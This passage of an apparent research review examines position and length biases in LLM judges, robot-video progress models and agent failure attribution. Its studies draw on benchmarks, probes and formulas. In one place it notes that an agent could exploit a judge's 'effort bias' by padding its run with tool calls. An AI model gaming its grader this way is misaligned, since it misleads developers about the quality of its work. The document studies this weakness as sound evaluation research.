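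The ending's strong effect is not surprising when the endings differ so much in content. One comparison controls for this better by reordering the conversation that ended in apology and praise so that the same turns ended in scolding. The model preferred the original order, as a rule that favours endings predicts. A plain sum or average of turn values cannot explain this preference. But reordering the turns also changes their meaning. An apology that ends a quarrel means more than one the user follows with new insults, so a careful reader with no position bias would also prefer the original.

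The experimenter also asked the model after every turn how it was doing, on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither the sum of these ratings nor the last one reliably predicted which transcript it would choose:

- With one version of the scolding, the ratings for the conversation ending in apology summed to 48.4, against 52.8 for the reordered one. The model still chose the apology ending, with a probability of 1.00.
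- With another, the experimenter compared the original nine turns with a longer conversation that added four turns of sharp complaints about the output. The longer one ended on a lower rating (1.29 against 1.85), but the model chose it with a probability of 0.82.

The second case also counts against the peak-end rule, at least when the rule is applied to these ratings. The transcripts share their first nine turns, so the longer one's worst rating cannot be higher than the shorter one's. The longer one also ends on a lower rating. The shorter transcript therefore has the higher peak-end score, but the model picked the longer one.

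The model preferred the same bad episode with four more unpleasant turns attached in both versions where its answer was stable. This looks a lot like the choice of the students who preferred 90 seconds of cold water to 60. Perhaps the model preferred the longer conversation because complaints about the output read as milder than personal insults. Its own ratings are inconclusive, since the longer conversation ended on a higher rating in one of these versions and a lower one in the other. Two cases are far too few to settle the question.

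The turn ratings may be poor measurements. In *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) had a language model estimate, utterance by utterance, how two people in a conversation saw their situation. Uno found no peak-end relation between these estimates and what the people reported afterwards, and suspects this may be largely because the estimates were inaccurate. Anyone who tests the rule on agent runs will face the same difficulty, because the test depends on accurate step ratings.

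Models also differed in which part of an ending affected their judgments. The experimenter crossed three kinds of final user message (scolding, complaint, or apology and praise) with three kinds of final reply (silence, delivering the summary, or admitting failure), and measured how much each transcript's win rate changed when varying only the message or only the reply.

| What changed in the ending | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen-3.8-Flash |
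| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's messages | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| The assistant's replies | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The two Llama models mostly followed the user's last words, while Gemma and Qwen mostly followed what the assistant did. If that carried over to agent runs, a user's closing thanks would sway some judges and the agent's closing report would sway others. A finding about how the ending affects one judge would then be weak evidence about another.

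This is one small study of one task, and it covers only conversations. It also asked which experience was better, whereas a developer would ask which run did the job better. Rephrasing the question to be about the assistant's performance changed none of Llama-3.1-70B's 31 stable choices, which is mildly reassuring. But the assistant had almost nothing to do after the first turn, so a judge of its performance had little to weigh against the ending.

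### Duration neglect, or a taste for long runs?

The limited evidence suggests that a run's length, or something that goes with it, affects its grade, though not always in the same direction. If judges behaved like the film viewers, length would have little effect.

Wang and colleagues use "effort bias" to mean judges' preference for runs that call tools on tasks where the tools are irrelevant. An agent could exploit this bias by padding its run. The paper does not measure how common the bias is, and its overall accuracy figures can't show this because the two runs in most pairs were deliberately matched for length. On the tool-irrelevance tasks, for example, the better run averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse one 1,358.

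Safety cases are the exception. The unsafe run averaged 2,233 tokens and the safe one 1,219, because refusals are short. This length gap makes it harder to interpret the finding by Wang and colleagues that judges often excuse a final violation after many helpful turns. A judge following the peak-end rule should punish that violation as heavily as possible, because it is both the worst moment and the last, so excusing it is close to the opposite of the rule. But a judge that favors longer runs would make the same mistake, and so would one that averages over the steps. Judges also differ in how often they make it, with accuracy on the 51 safety pairs ranging from 41% for one mid-sized Qwen model to 85% for GPT-5.

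The padding test in *BabelJudge* could measure a preference for length by counting how often a judge prefers the padded copy of a correct run. The paper reports results only for text answers padded with repeated sentences, not for agent runs, and the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It chose the padded answer in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%), so it did not generally favour length when the extra text was plainly repetition. The paper does not report how often the model called these pairs a tie, which is the answer a judge with complete duration neglect would give.

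The web-agent analysis that Ameur and colleagues quote suggests the opposite, since its judges were much harsher on long successful runs. *WorldBench* (2026), which tested nine models on 1,600 task runs each, did find that success generally fell as runs got longer, most sharply once a run exceeded the usual length of a successful one. A judge that can't tell whether a run succeeded should therefore treat unusual length as a bad sign. The judges in the web-agent analysis were mistaken to do this for runs that had succeeded.

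Whether duration neglect is a fault depends on what the grade is for. In the cold-water experiment, every extra second of pain made the experience worse, so ignoring duration was an error. If a developer only wants to know whether the cereal reached the office, a judge should ignore thirty extra product pages, except as evidence of whether it did. If the developer pays for every step, a judge that gives both runs the same grade makes the same mistake as the students.

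## Do models that score robot video read progress from a frame's place in the sequence?

A judge with duration neglect ignores how long a run took. Some models that score robot video do the opposite and treat elapsed time as progress. These vision-language models take frames from one robot episode and a written instruction such as "fold the dress", and return a value for each frame, usually the percentage of the task completed so far. Researchers have studied the problem in video of real and simulated robots, so the findings may not apply to agents that work through text or screens.

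Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, measured progress by time. If an expert finishes a task in T frames, frame t has a value of t/T, so frame 15 of 30 has a value of 50%. This requires no hand labeling, but it makes the fraction of time elapsed the right answer on every expert video. Progress and elapsed time differ only when the robot stalls, drops something or undoes its own work.

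Developers use the changes between values to train a policy, the model that controls the robot. Ma and colleagues give each recorded action the weight

exp(τ × (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ)),

where v is the value before and after the action and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. The policy then copies most closely the actions that were followed by a jump in progress. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, use the values as a filter. They keep a chunk of ten actions for training only if the value is higher at its end than at its start.

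The values can also serve as a reward. *RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate how many seconds remain until the task is done, and rewards the robot for lowering that estimate. Ignoring discounting, a step that lowers the estimate from 40 seconds to 38 earns 2 points, and a fumble that then raises it to 45 loses 7. On real robots, policies trained online with this reward succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the strongest baseline.

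All three methods would be useless if the model only measured elapsed time. Its values would rise by the same amount at every frame, so every action would get the same weight, every chunk would pass the filter and every step would earn the same reward, whatever the robot did.

### Rising values, and the shuffling remedy

In 2024, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames from each robot video in their original order and asked it to estimate the completion percentage at each frame. The model tended to return steadily rising values for every video, often close to a straight line, regardless of how well the robot had done. Ma and colleagues suspect that training on ordered video, for tasks such as captioning, teaches models to rely on the order itself.

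Showing the model one frame at a time, without the rest of the video, does not help. On RT-1, a large set of robot demonstrations, the values it gave single frames had almost no relation to the frames' true order, with a value-order correlation (VOC) of −0.08. VOC is the rank correlation between the predicted values and the order of the frames. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement).

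Their method, Generative Value Learning, shows the model the whole video with the frames shuffled. The model assigns each frame a progress percentage while seeing its earlier answers, and the researchers sort the values into the original frame order. Only the first frame stays in place, because many videos look equally plausible backwards, such as a drawer opening or closing. With shuffling, VOC on the RT-1 videos was 0.74.

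Shuffling the frames also roughly separated successful runs from failed ones. A model can often put a successful run back in order from its content, but a failed run is harder to reorder because it contains repeated attempts and near-identical frames. On six simulated two-armed tasks, Ma and colleagues counted a run as successful if its VOC exceeded 0.5. This was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they asked the model directly whether the run had succeeded. Without shuffling, successful and failed runs had similar score distributions.

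Shuffling the frames only partly solves the problem. On 250 harder two-armed household tasks, the median VOC was only 0.12, although one worked example in the prompt raised it to 0.37. *ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) tested both ordered and shuffled frames on 543 simulated videos of expert demonstrations disturbed with random movements. It calculated true progress from the distances between the gripper, the object and its goal. When the frames were in order, the model's scores often rose steadily through stalls and setbacks. Shuffling reduced this problem, but the scores were still far from the true progress. Errors were most common when the model had more than about ten frames in its input.

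### Shuffling during training

Huang and colleagues shuffled frames during training instead of in the prompt. They trained their model, RynnValue, on more than 7,000 hours of robot and human video, taking eight frames at irregular times from each clip. Half of the training sequences were in random order, and the rest moved mostly forwards with occasional jumps back.

They also isolated the value outputs from one another. RynnValue produces each frame's estimate at special input positions after that frame. If the positions for the fourth frame could attend to those for the first three, the model could continue the series (40, 38, 36 and so on) and largely ignore the image. During training, Huang and colleagues blocked each group of value positions from attending to any other group, and blocked later frames from passing the information along.

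To see what each measure contributed, they removed one at a time and tested the model on 976 videos from six robot datasets that were not in its training data. The model had to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. The score is Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly.

| Version of RynnValue | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.704 |
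| Value outputs not isolated | 0.611 |
| Evenly spaced frames in training | 0.207 |
| Frames not shuffled in training | 0.159 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.704 means the model ranks about 85% of pairs correctly, and 0.159 means about 58%, not far above guessing. Spacing the frames evenly lowered the score almost as much as fixing their order, although the evenly spaced frames were still shuffled. Regular gaps evidently gave the model another way to guess the values without looking closely at the images. The benefit of isolation is less certain, because the version without it did slightly better on one of the six datasets.

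At inference, RynnValue receives frames in chronological order and without the barrier. The researchers could restore chronological order because frame order was an unreliable clue to progress during training.

### When chronological order does better

Hu and colleagues tried both orders with a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, in a single prompt modelled on Generative Value Learning. One test used short clips, about 32 frames on average, of a simulated robot moving one of two objects. Each clip came once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction that named the other object, which the robot never approached. Chronological order did better than shuffled order, with a VOC of 0.637. (They print only the chronological scores for this test.)

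The other test used 4,096 episodes of long household tasks. The episodes averaged 390 frames, and 2,204 of them succeeded. The researchers applied the ten-action filter to these episodes and trained a policy on what it kept.

| Frame order | Value rises over the chunk (kept) | No change | Value falls | Success of the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological | 3.58% | 95.20% | 1.22% | 0.0% |
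| Shuffled | 14.80% | 70.50% | 14.70% | 34.1% |

Training on every chunk, with no filter, gave 44.2%, so both versions of the filter did harm.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The short clips all show experts, so when the instruction is correct, true progress rises throughout and chronological order is a valid clue to it. Shuffling removes that clue, and the model must then sort about thirty similar pictures. VOC also depends only on how the values rank across the whole clip, whereas the filter keeps a ten-frame chunk only if the value changes within it. Suppose a model gives 0% to the first half of a 390-frame episode and 100% to the second half. Its VOC is about 0.87, but only 10 of the 380 possible chunks contain the jump, so the filter discards the other 97%.

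Rounding to whole percentages cannot explain the flat values, since a steady climb over 390 frames would add about 2.6 points every ten frames. More likely, the model repeated itself because it had to produce hundreds of values in one response.

On the short clips, Qwen3.6-27B's values didn't simply rise with time either. When the instruction named the wrong object, they were flat or falling for 90% of the clip, on average. But values that hardly move would also pass this check, and other results suggest that Qwen3.6-27B's moved too little. Its average final value under the correct instruction was only 35 points above its average highest value under the wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro's values rose whatever happened, while Qwen3.6-27B's mostly stayed still, but the two experiments also used different numbers of frames (30 against several hundred), so the change can't be attributed to newer models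 alone.

Shuffling produced more movement on the long tasks, but rises and falls were almost equally common, so the changes look more like noise than measurement, although the rises could have been larger than the falls. The same Qwen model did much better in Hu and colleagues' full system, where one agent proposes a timeline of events and another checks it against the video before assigning percentages. A policy trained on chunks selected that way succeeded 57.9% of the time.

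### A perfect score for counting

A model that receives the frames in order can get a VOC of 1 by counting them, whereas a model that receives them shuffled has to work out their order from the pictures to score high. Robometer, a reward model trained on robot video, scored 0.983 on Hu and colleagues' short clips. Yet when the instruction named the wrong object, its values rose during 76% of the clip, so it assigned progress to a task the robot had not begun.

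*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that a model can't pass just by tracking elapsed time. The test plays a video of a successful attempt forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. Progress should rise until the turning point and fall afterwards, while playback time keeps increasing. The score, Cycle-VOC, averages two correlations, which compare the model's predictions with rising progress in the forward half and with falling progress in the reverse half. A model that only tracks elapsed time gets correlations of 1 and −1, so its score is 0.

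A third score, Memory-VOC, is ordinary VOC computed on long tasks in which the robot returns to similar-looking positions after finishing part of the work. The table covers 35 household and workplace tasks, in simulation and on real robots.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time counter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Flora | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
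| TOPReward (32 billion parameters) | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Robometer | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| RoboReward (8 billion) | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| RynnValue (8 billion) | 0.74 | 0.83 | −0.25 |

TOPReward scores a video by the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to the answer "True" when asked whether the task is complete. Its VOC is almost the same as Flora's, but its Cycle-VOC is much lower. If its forward half scored about 0.94, its reverse half must have scored about −0.43, so its values tended to keep rising while the video showed the work being undone. Its high Memory-VOC is weak evidence of memory, because a time counter also scores 1 on that metric.

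RynnValue and Robometer show the opposite pattern, following reversals well but failing when similar scenes recur. Both were trained on sequences that ran partly backwards, which may have taught them to rely less on frame order and made it harder to tell a tidy table before the work from a tidy table after it. Sparse sampling could also be responsible, since Liu and colleagues gave each model only eight frames from the video so far.

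GPT-6.1 Sol does well on all three scores, so a model that receives frames in order does not have to show the steady rise in progress estimates seen in 2024. The instructions in its prompt helped: keep credit for finished work, and remove that credit if the work is undone.

But a reversed video is an easier test than a real mistake. Liu and colleagues also recorded robots making errors, such as putting a teapot down partly off its mat, and checked whether the value fell during the error. GPT-6.1 Sol's value fell in 54% to 66% of cases, depending on the group of recordings, while random values would fall in about half. The model may follow reversed videos much better because undoing a whole task changes the picture far more than misplacing one object does.

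### Replacing the evidence, or weighting it unevenly

A judge with uneven position weights still responds to what the agent did, but more strongly at some steps than at others. A pure time counter uses only a step's position. If it scored the cereal run step by step, it would put step 6 at 60% and step 10 at 100% whether or not the agent had changed the address.

Moving a fault through the run would therefore give a misleading result. The fault would not change the score wherever it was placed, so every position weight would be zero. An experimenter looking only for differences between positions might conclude that the judge had no position effect. Comparing the faulty copies with the clean original would reveal the problem, because they would all score the same.

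Real models can also fall between the two. Liu and colleagues compared runs in which a robot set out a tea set in different, equally valid orders. Robo-Dopamine 2.0, which estimates progress from pairs of frames, gave much more credit for placing the cups last than for placing them first. It also gave more credit for placing the canister last than first. Robometer's credit for the same subtask also varied with the order, but in a different pattern.

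The credit these models give a subtask depends on when it happens in the run, as well as on what the subtask is. This resembles an uneven position weight, except that it affects the credit for a step rather than the grade for the whole run. The difference may be justified, since the same action can contribute more at one stage of a task than at another. But in the tea-set runs every order reached the same result, and it is hard to see why putting down the cups should get more credit at the end.

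## Why would a language model weight an episode by position, and does reading it step by step help?

Researchers have proposed four causes for a position effect: what training rewards a model for retrieving, how the model stores its input, habits of judgement learned from human writing, and the wording of the request. Only the experiments on wording used agent runs. The others used lists of words, numbers or simple facts. Their results can explain why a judge might retrieve some steps better than others, but not how it weighs the steps it has retrieved.

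### Retrieval demands and causal masking

A model learns during training which parts of its input tend to be useful. The 2025 paper *Lost in the Middle* tested whether this could produce a serial-position curve. It trained two GPT-2 models and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list, so every position mattered equally. In the running-span task, it had to output only the last one to seven items.

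Models trained on free recall reproduced nearly every item, but they tended to start with the beginning of the list, as people do. Models trained on running span did best on items near the end. With the two tasks combined, the GPT-2 models developed the U-shaped curve. The Llama model stayed almost perfect at every position, though it started recall at either end of the list.

The running-span task largely explains the recency effect, because it rewarded only the end of the list. The primacy effect is harder to explain, since free recall rewarded every position equally. The researchers attribute it partly to causal masking, the rule in GPT-style models that each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Earlier tokens can therefore influence more of the sequence than later ones.

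*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows mathematically how this advantage grows with depth. Suppose an input has three tokens, and each layer replaces every token with the equal-weight average of itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the third token is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages tokens that already contain the ones before them, so the third token becomes 61% first token, 28% second and 11% third. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

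Real models differ from this simplified account. The same paper finds that position encodings, which tell the model how far apart two tokens are, partly offset the drift. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that modern large models do not show the predicted collapse onto the first token. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) found the opposite tendency in short texts. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Phi-2, the influence of the most recent words grew from layer to layer, while the influence of the first words was weak and shrank. Causal masking therefore makes a primacy effect possible but does not guarantee one.

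The recall researchers also trained two other kinds of model on free recall to test the role of architecture. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and keeps a running summary, recalled the beginning of the list best and usually started there. T5, whose encoder reads the whole list in both directions, recalled all positions about equally well and started anywhere in the list. These results support one-directional reading as a cause of primacy, but not causal masking in particular, because a recurrent network has no attention mask and the two models differ in many other ways. Training the same transformer with and without the mask would be a cleaner test.

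They also looked at attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they contain. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks hurt free recall, most of all for the first item, but had no significant effect on running span. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the disruption removed the U shape.

None of these experiments involved a judge, but if this account holds for judges, training one on episodes whose decisive evidence can fall anywhere should make it weight positions more evenly.

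### Models with a decaying memory

State-space models replace attention with a memory of fixed size, which they update after every token:

h(t) = A(t) × h(t−1) + B(t) × x(t),

where h is the memory, x is the new token, A sets how much of the old memory survives and B sets how much of the new token enters. The model multiplies each item by A again at every later token. A channel that keeps 90% per token retains 35% of an item after ten tokens and 0.5% after fifty, which favours recent items. A channel that keeps 99.9% still holds 95% after fifty, so it can preserve the opening.

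Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found that a state-space model with 7 billion parameters recalled facts best from the beginning and end of a list. They gave it lists of 8 to 128 facts, such as "Mike likes Todd", and asked about one of them. When they blocked the channels that kept most of the early input while the model read the first fact, recall of that fact fell sharply. Blocking the same number of random channels hardly changed it. Inserting random tokens between the list and the question hurt recall of the latest facts most, as expected if the model's memory decays.

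Slow channels explain why an early fact survives, but not why the first fact is recalled better than the tenth, since they would keep both. The first fact may have an advantage partly because the memory starts empty. When Airlangga and colleagues filled one layer's memory with random values before the list began, accuracy in the middle of the list rose and the accuracy curve flattened.

The dip was also deeper when every fact used the same verb. Agent records are repetitive too, with many tool calls in the same format, so a judge of this type might do worse on the middle of a run than on the middle of varied prose.

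A model with decaying memory does not always favor the latest items. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained S4, an older design, to say whether a number had appeared in a list of 64 to 256 numbers. When the question came right after the list, S4 was most accurate on the earliest numbers and least accurate on the latest. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was equally accurate at all positions. The effect of position therefore has to be measured for each model, even among judges with decaying memory.

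### Habits learned from human text

People may put important points at the beginning and end of what they write to suit human memory, and models may learn to favor those positions from their writing. Janik (2023) argued for this in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* after finding that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled facts at the beginning and end of a list better than those in the middle. He gave it lists of up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by unrelated text and a question.

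He had two reasons to doubt that the architecture was responsible. The smallest Pythia model had the same kind of position encoding as the larger ones but showed no recency effect. And GPT-J's accuracy at first rose as he added more filler ("Humpty Dumpty", repeated) between the list and the question, whereas a built-in preference for nearby text should have made it fall.

Both observations are evidence against a simple architectural cause of recency, but they don't show that human writing is the cause. A model can learn recency from any training data that rewards it, as in the running-span experiment. Primacy also appeared in models that weren't trained on human prose, in both the free-recall experiments and Morita's. Human text therefore isn't necessary for a position effect, though it may strengthen one.

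Models do not always reproduce the human serial-position curve. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, Llama 3 and Mistral which words had been in a 12-word list, and all three recognised the listed words perfectly at every position. However, perfect scores can't show an effect of position, and the human curve is also flatter for recognition than for recall.

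Cao and colleagues found a different weakness with a harder test. GPT-4.1 studied 980 pairs of invented objects and locations, then judged in one long conversation whether it had studied each of 1,960 pairs. Half of these were new combinations of the same parts. As the conversation grew, its accuracy fell from 91% to 67%. It still recognised the pairs it had studied, but the share of new combinations it accepted as old rose from 13% to 65%. A judge with this weakness might credit an agent with a step it never took. In the cereal run, it could combine the office address in the request with the address line at checkout and wrongly conclude that the agent had changed the address.

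These tests measure memory rather than judgement. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) comes nearer to judgement by measuring 32 cognitive biases in language models. It found that the models' bias patterns grouped more closely by pretrained model than by the instruction data used for fine-tuning. Pretraining combines an architecture with a body of text, and this result doesn't separate their effects. Researchers could separate them by training one architecture on two versions of the same text, with the passages in a different order in each.

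### The wording of the request

A judge may also favour one end of a run because its instructions ask for something that tends to occur there. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent never recovers, while the Who&When benchmark looks for the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. In one Who&When run, a web-browsing agent failed, and the coordinating agent recovered by giving the job to a file-reading agent. An invented file path later caused the run to fail. Who&When labels the browsing failure and *AgentRx* labels the invented path, so no judge can match both.

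Some prompts explicitly favour certain positions. The prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* describes steps 1 to 3 as often normal exploration. It instructs the judge to choose the earliest step when several candidates look similar, and not to pick a later step merely because the failure becomes visible there. A judge that followed these instructions would rarely blame the first three steps and would favour early steps after that. Someone who measured its choices without reading the prompt could mistake this pattern for the model's own bias.

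The airline experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* changed only the wording, and the judge's choices shifted. This makes wording the best-supported of the four causes for agent runs, but only for naming a step, not for grading.

### Three ways to read a failed run

Changing how a judge reads a run can also help to identify the cause. If a judge overlooks steps because the input is long, giving it the run in pieces should help. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, made the comparison on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, which they compiled. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. The judge, GPT-4o, read each failed run in one of three ways:

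- All at once: it received the whole record and named the step.
- Step by step: it received the record one step at a time, decided whether the newest step contained a mistake, and stopped at the first one it found.
- Binary search: it decided which half of the record contained the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remained.

The short runs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones have 5 to 130. The table shows how often the judge named the labelled step when its prompt included the correct answer to the agents' task and when it didn't.

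| Procedure | Short runs, answer given | Short runs, no answer | Long runs, answer given | Long runs, no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 12.5% | 13.5% | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| Binary search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reading helps because models struggle to find things in long inputs. The table supports this only weakly. The percentages for the long runs correspond to between two and five correct answers out of fewer than 60. On the short runs, reading everything at once did worse than random choice, even though ten steps is not a long input. A judge that does worse than chance systematically puts the fault in the wrong place, perhaps because it applies a different standard for what counts as decisive.

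Step-by-step reading also loses the wider context, and on the long runs it used about five times as many tokens as a single pass. It identified the responsible agent in 26–35% of runs, compared with 51–55% for a single pass. When the researchers accepted any answer within five steps of the label, the single pass did better (43% against 34%), so it often came close to the right step but missed it.

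The advantage of reading step by step varies with the judge and the collection of runs. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, compared single-pass reading, step-by-step reading and binary search, using three judges on five collections of failed runs. Step-by-step reading beat the single pass in 11 of the 15 combinations but was the best procedure in only 8. On one collection, binary search found the right step 60% of the time with Qwen3.5-9B and 10% with GPT-4o. A judge that habitually chose the same half of the run could produce this gap, because its score would depend on where the labeled steps cluster.

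### Information the judge has but does not use

Newer models do much better on the same benchmark, though they still miss most faults in long runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results in October 2026:

| Model | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
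| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

All five models clearly beat the rule of always naming the second step, which is right on 26% of the short runs. The percentages for the long runs are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, so the best and worst models differ by only four runs there.

To test whether wrong answers reflect missing information, Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, in this case at the last token of each step. They learned from labelled runs to recognise the step at fault. The probes identified the faulty step in 37–48% of short runs and 18–29% of long ones, compared with 11–24% and 4–18% for the best of three prompting procedures.

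The researchers conclude that the models encode more about the fault than appears in their answers. But only the probes learned from labelled examples. Activations also carry information about where a step falls, so a probe can learn which positions the labels favour. Position can't explain the whole result on short runs, where the probes beat the second-step rule by at least 10 points. Training a probe on step numbers alone would show how much of the probes' accuracy comes from position.

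A second experiment tested this more directly. The researchers used labelled runs to find attention heads, the units that direct a model's attention, that tended to focus on the faulty step. They then fed those heads' choice into the heads that produce the answer. Without labels for the test runs, this method beat the best prompting procedure for every model on both short and long runs. This suggests that the models had some information about the fault's location that they weren't using, although the selection could also pick a head that always attends to a common fault position.

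These results cover only small models. If larger judges have the same problem, neither repeating the evidence nor lengthening the context window will be enough to fix it.

### Errors that step-by-step reading adds

Stopping at the first mistake biases a judge's verdicts towards early steps, even if the judge is equally accurate at every step. Suppose it wrongly flags a sound step 5% of the time and never misses a real fault. It reaches a fault at step 21 only if it passes the 20 sound steps before it, which happens with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. For a fault at step 51, the probability is 8%. This may be why the accuracy of step-by-step reading fell especially steeply with length in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. On runs of 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three procedures was close to zero.

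Scoring every step separately and picking the worst favors later steps, because the damage from an early mistake is often easier to see than the mistake itself, as in the coding runs that *TrajAudit* diagnosed. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 took the agent to an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also went wrong. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. Their system, SOAP, uses a model's attention to estimate which later steps draw on a given step, and raises that step's fault score if those later steps look faulty.

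With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP identified the right step in 48% of the short runs and 34% of the long ones, compared with 11% and 16% for step-by-step prompting. It needs no step labels to build its scores, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

The suspected causes predict different results from step-by-step reading:

| Suspected cause | Expected effect on the position weights |
| --- | --- |
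| Uneven retrieval from a long input | Flatter weights, because each step is the newest text when the judge assesses it |
| A habit of forming an overall impression | Flatter weights only if a formula, and not the model, combines the step verdicts |
| The wording of the request | No change unless the question changes too |

None of these studies can test the predictions, because none measured position weights before and after the procedure changed. They measured how often a judge named the right step, which can improve without the weights becoming more even. For example, if a new procedure raises the share of faults a judge finds from 30% to 45% at either end and from 10% to 25% in the middle, the judge is more accurate everywhere but the gap is still 20 points. These counts also don't show how much a fault would lower a grade. Mohammadi's refund runs can't test the predictions either, because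 the kind of fault changed with its position.

### Judges that investigate

Step-by-step reading can't supply evidence that is missing from the record, but a judge with tools can look for it, for example by opening the file the agent claims to have edited. *AJ-Bench* tests this on 516 runs covering web search, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, it replays the agent's actions to restore the final state of the environment, which the judge can then inspect. It includes long successful runs and short failed ones so that length doesn't reveal the outcome.

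Tools raised the F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59.0% to 72.4% and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64.5% to 77.3%. For comparison, a judge that passed every run would score 67% on a set in which half the runs succeeded. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint files but only 2 on databases. Raising the limit on rounds of investigation also helped, especially when it was low.

More evidence and more reasoning did not always help. GPT-5 mini scored 76.0% at medium reasoning effort and 73.8% at high. On Word documents, it scored about 77% with a screenshot and 55% when a text description of the screen was added, though that comparison used only 24 runs. Judges that search the web also depend on a stable connection.

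Barke and colleagues combine step-by-step checks with a single reading of the whole run. Their system writes checks based on the tool descriptions, any policy the agent has to follow and the run so far, and applies them at each step. If an agent reports 11 available T-shirt options, for example, a check recounts them in the shop's data. One judge then reads the run along with a list of the violations and the evidence for each. This improved identification of the critical step by an average of 75% over earlier methods. Because the judge is supposed to choose the first violation that explains the failure, false alarms early in the list could still lead it to pick a step that is too early.

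The tool-using judges in *AJ-Bench* gave only a pass or a fail, so their position weights are unknown too. Inspecting the final state should make a fault's position matter less if the fault leaves a lasting trace. In the cereal run, the judge could open the order and find the home address whether the mistake happened at step 2 or step 9. But a rude message to the user, or a private file that the agent opened and closed, would leave no trace in the final state, so the judge would still have to rely on its reading of the record.

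## What would an agent learn from a position-weighted reward?

A grade that is slightly off because of where a mistake happened does little harm in a single evaluation, but training uses thousands of grades, and a judge's position weights bias them all in the same way. Combining the standard formula for learning from a score with the weighted-sum model of a judge predicts what the agent would learn. The experiments closest to testing these predictions trained models to write single answers, not to act as agents.

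### How much credit each action gets

At step t, the agent picks action aₜ with probability π(aₜ | hₜ), where the history hₜ is everything it has done and seen so far. Let S be the judge's score for the whole run. Training moves the model's parameters along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the average score fastest:

∇J = E[S × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)], with gₜ = ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ).

Here gₜ is the adjustment that makes action aₜ more likely, and E is the average over many runs. The same score multiplies every action's adjustment. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which uses the run's advantage in place of its score.

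Now replace S with w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ. By step t the agent can no longer change the quality of earlier steps, so those terms are constants that multiply gₜ. On average gₜ is zero, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The earlier terms therefore cancel over many runs, which leaves

∇J = E[g₁ × (w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ) + g₂ × (w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ) + … + gₙ × wₙqₙ].

Each action's credit is the weighted sum of the qualities of the steps it can still affect. An action that affects only its own step gets wₜ, the weight on that step, times the credit it deserves.

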